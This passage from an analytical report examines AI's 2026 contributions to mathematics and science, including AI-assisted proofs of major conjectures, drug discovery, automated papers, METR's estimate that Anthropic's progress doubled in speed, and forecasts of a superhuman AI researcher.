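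One of the October papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from those where hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can find even a slightly better approximation than the standard one, unless P = NP.

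The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which Moshkovitz says the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", but that the paper is so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. Here the AI supplied much of the method as well as the answer.

Other proofs relied more visibly on human ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises one of his own favourite techniques in two of the proofs. The two problems were almost unrelated, and Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative".

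### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function outside a known, simple set has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. One of the October papers had already proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which means the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis reduces this bound to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, the possible error falls from about 10^21 to about 10^12.

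On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. It was the most famous result of the year, but it involved more human direction than hundreds of lesser-known ones. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) says that Alpöge directed the search, starting with an easier case and then moving to one where two ideas seemed likely to combine, while Claude came up with a key step near the end.

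The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean code, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Checking it took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists four checks: that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves this exact statement, and that the proof is valid. Computers did most of the last three, but the first needed people who understood both Lean and number theory.

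In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns two similar formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Determinants of large tables are quick to compute, but Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that with the best known method for permanents, the work keeps doubling as the table grows. If the conjecture is true, no method using only addition and multiplication can avoid such rapid growth.

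Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart on 23 November. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. People had posed the question 47 years earlier.

### Counting the solved problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them. AI, or people who mostly had a lot of help from it, solved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for one year was four. The recent pace is therefore at least 68 times the earlier average. If it continued, the remaining problems would be solved in about 13 months, though they may well be harder.

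AI did more than search for counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

Counting mentions avoids relying on one person's opinion of what matters, but it favours problems with a name and a precise statement. Vaguer questions, such as how some object should be defined, can guide a field for decades without appearing on the list.

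### Hypotheses in days, tests in years

In most sciences, a good idea is only the first step towards a discovery. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, starts from a research goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. Its agents propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and rework the best. Genewein and colleagues say some work could become very cheap, and give the example of running such tournaments to find new uses for existing drugs.

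In the best-known test, researchers at Imperial College London asked the AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, its top suggestion was that they use tails from a variety of viruses, which the laboratory had established over about a decade but not yet published. Comparing two days with a decade overstates what the AI did, because it had an earlier paper by the same group that contained part of the answer, and the decade included the experiments needed to confirm it. In another test, the co-scientist suggested existing drugs for a form of leukaemia. Some of them slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory, which is useful but far from showing that they help patients.

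Automated laboratories also speed up some of the testing. In an example from early 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company. The model designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, the robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the protein was 40% below the previous best. People chose the goal and the measure of success, and handled some of the materials. The experiment suited automation because the reactions were small and quick, the robots could run thousands of them at once, and each produced a number the model could try to improve.

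Drugs for people take much longer to test. Rentosertib is a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein it targets and to design the molecule. The company says it took about 18 months to go from the start of the project to a candidate ready for preclinical testing, in early 2021, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. In a later trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. These results are encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people.

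In September 2026, Insilico announced the first dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years if all goes well. The project would then have taken 10 to 11 years, with AI saving one to two and a half years. If AI had found the molecule instantly, patients' wait would have been only about a seventh shorter.

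AI could help more by choosing better drug candidates. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI doubled the success rate to two in ten, companies would need half as many trials for each approved drug, although each trial would take just as long.

### Papers written from start to finish by AI

The Japanese company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist to automate the whole research process in machine learning, where experiments need only a computer. The system proposes an idea, searches the literature, writes and runs the code, plots the results, drafts a paper and reviews the draft. The first version, in 2024, produced papers for less than $15 each.

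In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers written by the second version of its AI Scientist system to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. Sakana's staff had selected the three from a larger number of drafts. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI. One paper, which reported that a method for improving neural networks had not worked, scored 6.33 on average. That was high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew the paper as planned. The other two scored too low. Sakana's staff found citation mistakes in the papers and judged that none of the three would have been accepted at a main conference, where a much smaller share of submissions gets in.

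When the computer scientist Joeran Beel and colleagues independently tested the first version, five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The system also presented well-known ideas as new, and one of its papers contained placeholder text instead of conclusions. Models have since become far better at coding, but that doesn't ensure their ideas are worth testing. In a more recent trial of leading agents by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, expert reviewers still rejected the agents' papers.

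### Where each result belongs

The table uses the four grades from the start of this report: (1) AI as a tool, (2) AI that solves a problem people chose, (3) AI that runs a project under direction, and (4) AI that chooses its own questions.

| Result | Who chose the question | Who supplied the method | How the answer was tested | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Mathematicians, then OpenAI's staff | Agents, steered by staff and helped by earlier human work | Lean | Second, close to third |
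| Unique Games Conjecture | Mathematicians | Mostly AI | Lean | Second |
| Riemann hypothesis | Mathematicians | Alpöge and Claude together | Lean, with experts checking the statement | Between first and second |
| VP ≠ VNP | Mathematicians | Mostly AI | Lean | Second |
| AI co-scientist | Scientists | AI proposed the ideas, people designed the tests | Laboratory experiments | Between first and second |
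| GPT-5 and Ginkgo's laboratory | The companies' staff | AI, within set limits | Robotic measurements | Second |
| Rentosertib | The company | AI and chemists | Trials in patients | Between first and second |
| The AI Scientist | AI, within a broad topic | AI | Workshop reviewers and staff | Third |

The AI Scientist has the highest grade for independence but the least important results. King's warning that independence and merit are different applies across the record, since no system has yet been both as independent as The AI Scientist and as capable as the models that proved the theorems.

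### Do famous problems count?

People who think AI has already reached this stage can point out that human scientists rarely meet the fourth grade either. Andrew Wiles did not pose Fermat's Last Theorem, and many doctoral students get their topic from a supervisor. Solving hard problems also takes more than technique. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should require a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes this remark and adds that nobody can yet say whether Alpöge's proof contains such ideas, because it is so long and rough.

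Many mathematicians think theorems are not the main product of mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding". Bessis describes one of his best theorems as shockingly easy to prove once he had got the preliminaries right. The difficult part was deciding what to define and what to ask. A list of open problems contains only the questions that remain after somebody has done that work.

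Judgement is also harder to test than proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open problems that relies on mathematicians' opinions to separate major results from minor ones. Proof Atlas, which Leech and colleagues cite, uses AI to rank the top 500 open problems, so models can at least imitate human opinions about importance, though people have already discussed these problems at length.

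One earlier result comes closer to an AI finding its own question. Anthropic reports that when its staff asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, Claude failed but proved a different theorem while trying. It offered to write up the proof and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Nobody had asked for that theorem, but people had set the direction, and Anthropic's mathematicians worked out how the result related to earlier research.

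Solving famous problems should count as a separate stage from autonomous discovery. A long proof requires a system to judge which intermediate questions are worth pursuing, so AI must already have some research judgement. But the final theorem provides a way to check whether each choice helped. A system deciding what a field should study next has no comparable check, and AI did badly on METR's small test of research design. This is weak evidence that the last step is hard, because few groups have tried to train or test AI for it.

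### What this means for forecasts

Forecasts that put scientific discovery after all routine work are wrong if "discovery" means solving problems that people have posed, because AI reached that stage in mathematics while robots still couldn't reliably clean a kitchen. The forecasts could still be right if "discovery" means the fourth grade. A forecaster who now redefines the last stage that way should say so, because a forecast can't be tested if its final stage moves whenever AI reaches it.

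The proofs also took less compute than expected under some models. If OpenAI's internal model has a trillion active parameters, writing 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 3. Reading the agents' messages and files could have made the total several times larger. The October results took perhaps 1 to 20 million tokens each, thousands of times fewer than the Navier–Stokes result.

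The training that made the model capable took far more compute, but even that is hard to reconcile with *GATE*'s default settings. If the largest training runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year after Grok 3, they reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Adding better algorithms and the maximum allowance for extra inference gives 10^30.9 to 10^31.4 effective FLOP. With a FLOP gap of six, AI could then do only 16–23% of all tasks. Proving a Millennium Prize theorem would therefore have to be among the quarter of tasks in the economy that need the least compute. Either the usual idea of which work is advanced is badly wrong, or *GATE*'s threshold for full automation is too high.

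Such proofs should soon be cheap. If the cost falls fourfold a year, as in Genewein and colleagues' scenario, a $6.5 million search will cost about $1,600 in six years. The cost of a drug trial won't fall as fast, because most of the money goes on people, clinics and time. A forecast that gives one date or one compute threshold for "scientific discovery" therefore combines fields with very different limits. Williams also suggests that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

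### A test of the fourth grade

In a convincing demonstration of autonomous discovery, an AI system would receive a field and a budget but no list of problems. Before starting, it would publish the questions it had chosen and why it considered them important. It would then do the research without people steering it or selecting its best results. Human research groups with similar budgets would do the same. Specialists would compare all the questions without knowing which came from AI, and other laboratories or proof checkers would test the answers.

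The judges should return after two or three years to count how often other researchers have built on each result, because first impressions of importance are often wrong. If the AI's questions prove about as fruitful as those of good human groups, it will have met the fourth grade in that field. Mathematics could be the first field to allow such a test, since a computer can check the answers. A similar result in biology would be stronger evidence of AI's ability to do science in general, but the system would also need to commission experiments and wait for them to finish.

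Listing the questions in advance matters most, because a system that can prove hundreds of theorems in a day will produce a few that look important in hindsight.

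## Does progress speed up once AI does AI research?

Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and AI's help with research is probably part of the reason. The strongest version of the third view predicts that the rate of progress will keep rising, but one year of data is too little to tell whether the rate is still rising or rose only once.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

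From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not ask to try the models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

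METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year, so the earlier trend was about 15.

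| Analysis | Recent rate, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The main analysis may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which makes the later rate look more impressive.

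The scores might also reflect a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its earlier ones, and switching to a larger model could raise scores once without changing the rate of progress afterwards. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support this explanation, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. Adding the latest unreleased model raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. In dprkay's refit, a jump at Mythos followed by a smaller acceleration, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data well.

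### Could the bend come from the scale?

METR can conclude that progress has doubled in speed only by assuming that a point on AECI represents the same improvement at the top of the scale as lower down. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Suppose a company's yearly models score 100, 110, 120 and 130 on one index and 100, 105, 115 and 135 on another. Both indexes rank the models in the same order, so the ranking can't be used to determine whether gains were steady, as on the first index, or doubled every year, as on the second.

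When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The rate for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If a fault in the measurement scale had caused OpenAI's acceleration, Anthropic's models should have sped up when they reached the same scores, but they apparently didn't. The data are sparse, but a single distorted stretch of the scale is unlikely to explain both accelerations.

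OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, when coding agents weren't yet good enough to help much with research, so coding agents can't explain that speed-up. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that reasoning training caused both OpenAI's speed-up and Anthropic's a year later. If AI's help with research had produced a separate speed-up, the leading models should by now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. However, Anthropic was already selling reasoning models by mid-2025, so this explanation requires that the company greatly expanded reasoning training only later that year. Anthropic's records of training compute would show whether it did, but while METR has seen them, they aren't public.

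### How METR arrived at 80%

METR estimates that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed about 0.72 of that 0.9 increase, and the rate without AI would have been about 1.2.

The figure is a subjective judgement, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. METR was confident that training compute had not been growing faster, which ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but that AI had since become the main cause. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence on this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

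In interviews, one researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so the team skipped some experiments, but that with AI's help it now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave these polls little weight.

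Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore can't check whether algorithms improved faster as researchers used AI more. They also can't examine METR's finding that no bottleneck was in sight, which is very important for judging whether progress will keep accelerating. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

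Outside access is useful even with heavy redactions, as an earlier episode shows. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup by a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

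Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share was less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the compute for training runs, but companies also use chips to test ideas. A company whose researchers can test more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

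If labour and research compute both quadrupled, progress would be four times as fast, with labour contributing a factor of 2.1 and compute a factor of 1.9. Labour would then account for about 55% of the speedup, and applying that share to METR's 80% would attribute 44% to AI.

METR could reply that AI also caused the second part, if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive. That would be a fair description of the past, but it doesn't support the case for runaway progress in software, because the loop in the third view has to work on a fixed set of chips. A speed-up that depends on buying more chips will last only as long as the company can get them.

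### Why more code does not mean equally fast progress

Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much their researchers use AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day as before. Anthropic says this figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality.

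Even if all the code were as good as before, researchers also read, plan, discuss and wait. In July, METR (2026) estimated how much they gain overall with a standard economic formula,

u = M^β,

where u is the increase in a researcher's total output, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that used to go on coding. If M is 8 and β is a half, u is 2.8. The calculation assumes no help with anything except code, so the true gain could be larger.

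Two further factors limit how much extra research labour improves the models. Software progress speeds up less than proportionally with labour, because experiments also need chips. Software is also only one source of better models, since companies train them with more compute each year. The table adjusts several estimates of extra labour for both factors. It uses Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55, holds research compute constant, and assumes that compute and algorithms previously contributed equally to progress.

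| Basis of the estimate | Increase in research labour | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' estimate of the value of their work | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Eightfold code output | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Labour needed to explain METR's main estimate | 6.5 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's Slack polls | 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.5 times |

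The top row comes from a survey that METR (2026) published in May. Participants thought AI had made them about three times as fast, but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. When asked about specific dates, they estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. People who get through trivial jobs faster may do more of them, so speed overstates value. The Slack polls were about speed, which is another reason to doubt that Anthropic's researchers achieve 12 times as much.

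Producing eight times as much code should therefore give an overall speed-up of about 1.4, the same figure METR obtained when it included all developers' models. The match may be a coincidence. If the true figure is 1.9, AI must also be helping researchers a good deal with work other than coding, or other causes must have contributed more than METR thinks.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from faster progress to the labour needed to produce it. Doubling the pace of overall progress requires software to improve two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour if labour and experiments matter equally. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra thinks AI may now be multiplying labour about tenfold, and notes that this agrees with the Slack polls. But the calculation assumes that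 AI caused most of the doubling, so it isn't independent evidence that AI did.

Cotra also concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, but Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its filing for a stock market listing. The threshold compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR suspects that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been unusually slow, in which case doubling that rate might not be enough to cross the threshold.

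### What OpenAI's agents do all day

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its people worked. The median researcher now uses more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and the top tenth by usage use more than $7,000.

These figures measure effort, which may not produce results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of agents running for each eight-hour human day, including agents started by other agents. Ten agents that spend an afternoon on the same mistaken idea add ten times as many hours to the total as one agent that finds a better method in the same time.

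OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that every type had grown since January. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs also rose notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share. Agents are clearly useful for fixing problems. Attendance has fallen at sessions that some teams held to help colleagues with faulty experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. But people still choose the priorities, and they stepped in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Of the four grades of scientific work, this is mostly AI as a tool, with some problem-solving on tasks that people have chosen.

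Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI points out that its supply of compute had grown too. Chips still seem to have been scarce that month. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of security concerns, and their compute allocation fell by 59% over the following week. Work on other models absorbed about 85% of the freed compute. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, as one would expect if compute limited the pace of research, although this doesn't show how valuable those experiments were.

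### Longer tasks, but weak judgement

If AI sped up only the coding part of research, progress would eventually stall on the other parts, so it matters which abilities are improving. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's earlier warning about horizons above 16 hours applied to its old task set, which had too few long tasks.

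A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. At that pace, the 167-hour horizon that Kwa and colleagues expected between late 2028 and early 2031 would arrive around September 2027. Whether the pace is still increasing depends on which earlier estimate is used for comparison. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, and the rate has nearly doubled since then. But Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot before the update, and the rate has risen only 11% from that figure. Most of the acceleration in time horizons may therefore have come before AI agents were doing much research.

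Models did worse on work that needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Grading such arguments has little direct connection to AI research, but a researcher who can't tell a good argument from a bad one will have trouble choosing between two proposed experiments. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

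In April 2026, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of its four measures, likewise concentrated in programming and mathematics. It tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to the earlier data and checking how well it predicted the next six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall, which suggests a one-time change caused by a new training method. But several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well on individual measures. Epoch AI therefore could not say exactly how fast progress was growing, and its data can't rule out continuing acceleration.

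AI has improved most at work that can be checked, which is evidence both for and against the third view. Much of AI research is programming, so this progress may speed up further research. But AI has improved least at the parts of research that people still do, such as deciding which results to pursue. If AI doesn't get better at those parts, they will take up a growing share of researchers' time and the acceleration will fade.

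### Forecasts for 2027 and 2050

In their latest update, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey conducted in April and May 2026, reports much later forecasts. The median expert gave 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave 2047.

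Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. The panel's milestone was AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the occupation that takes AI longest to master, whereas a superhuman AI researcher has to excel at only one. The panel's dates were also conditional on the milestone arriving this century, so its medians exclude the chance that it comes later or never. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's November reports, which might have changed some minds. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

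These differences don't account for the whole gap. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect broader abilities to follow AI research skills within a year or two, on most of their estimates. Both forecasts can be right only if AI replaces the best AI researchers in 2027 and then takes another twenty years to master the remaining desk jobs. That could happen if research methods for coding and mathematics don't transfer to work without checkable answers, or if progress slows once easy ideas run out.

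Davidson thinks the evidence in METR's report strongly supports the conclusion that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but more weakly supports the conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Cotra estimates by simple extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the recent acceleration compounds. But extrapolating a compounding trend requires at least two measured increases in the rate, and METR has published only one.

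### What another year of data could settle

The most direct check is to measure AECI again in October 2027. Scores will have risen about 15 points over the year if progress has returned to its old rate, 29 if the new rate has held, and about 42 if the rate has doubled again over the year. Distinguishing a gain of 29 from one of 42 would provide the first good evidence for or against a self-reinforcing loop, but METR would need harder benchmarks, because models already score near the maximum on many existing ones. METR should also publish the result under several assumptions about task difficulty, since a finding that appeared under only one of them could be an artifact of the scale.

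A rising score would not show that AI had caused the rise. To test that, a company could randomly assign some research teams its newest model and others a model from six months earlier, and give every team the same chips. After a few months, it would count how many of each team's improvements still worked in a large training run. If the teams with the newer model produced twice as many, AI's contribution would be hard to dispute. If they wrote twice as much code but found no more improvements, something other than writing code would be limiting progress. Publishing the growth in research compute would also help show how much of the acceleration could be due to AI rather than to extra compute.

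The decisive test of the 2027 forecast is AI's research judgement. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. If that is right, people should by then be stepping in during only a small minority of day-long tasks, and planning should make up a substantial share of agents' work. METR's staff should also find some AI-designed evaluations as useful as their own in a blind comparison. The forecast will have failed if none of this has happened by the end of 2027 and companies still wouldn't exchange their best researchers for AI.

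One year's results cannot refute a median of 2050, but they could make it much less likely. For that to happen, AI would have to improve as fast at work with no checkable answers, such as negotiating a contract or running a school, as it does at programming, and the improvement would have to come from general advances in AI research rather than special training for each job. If coding horizons grew another tenfold in a year while AI barely improved at such work, the panel's dates would still look quite reasonable, even if a superhuman AI researcher had arrived on schedule.
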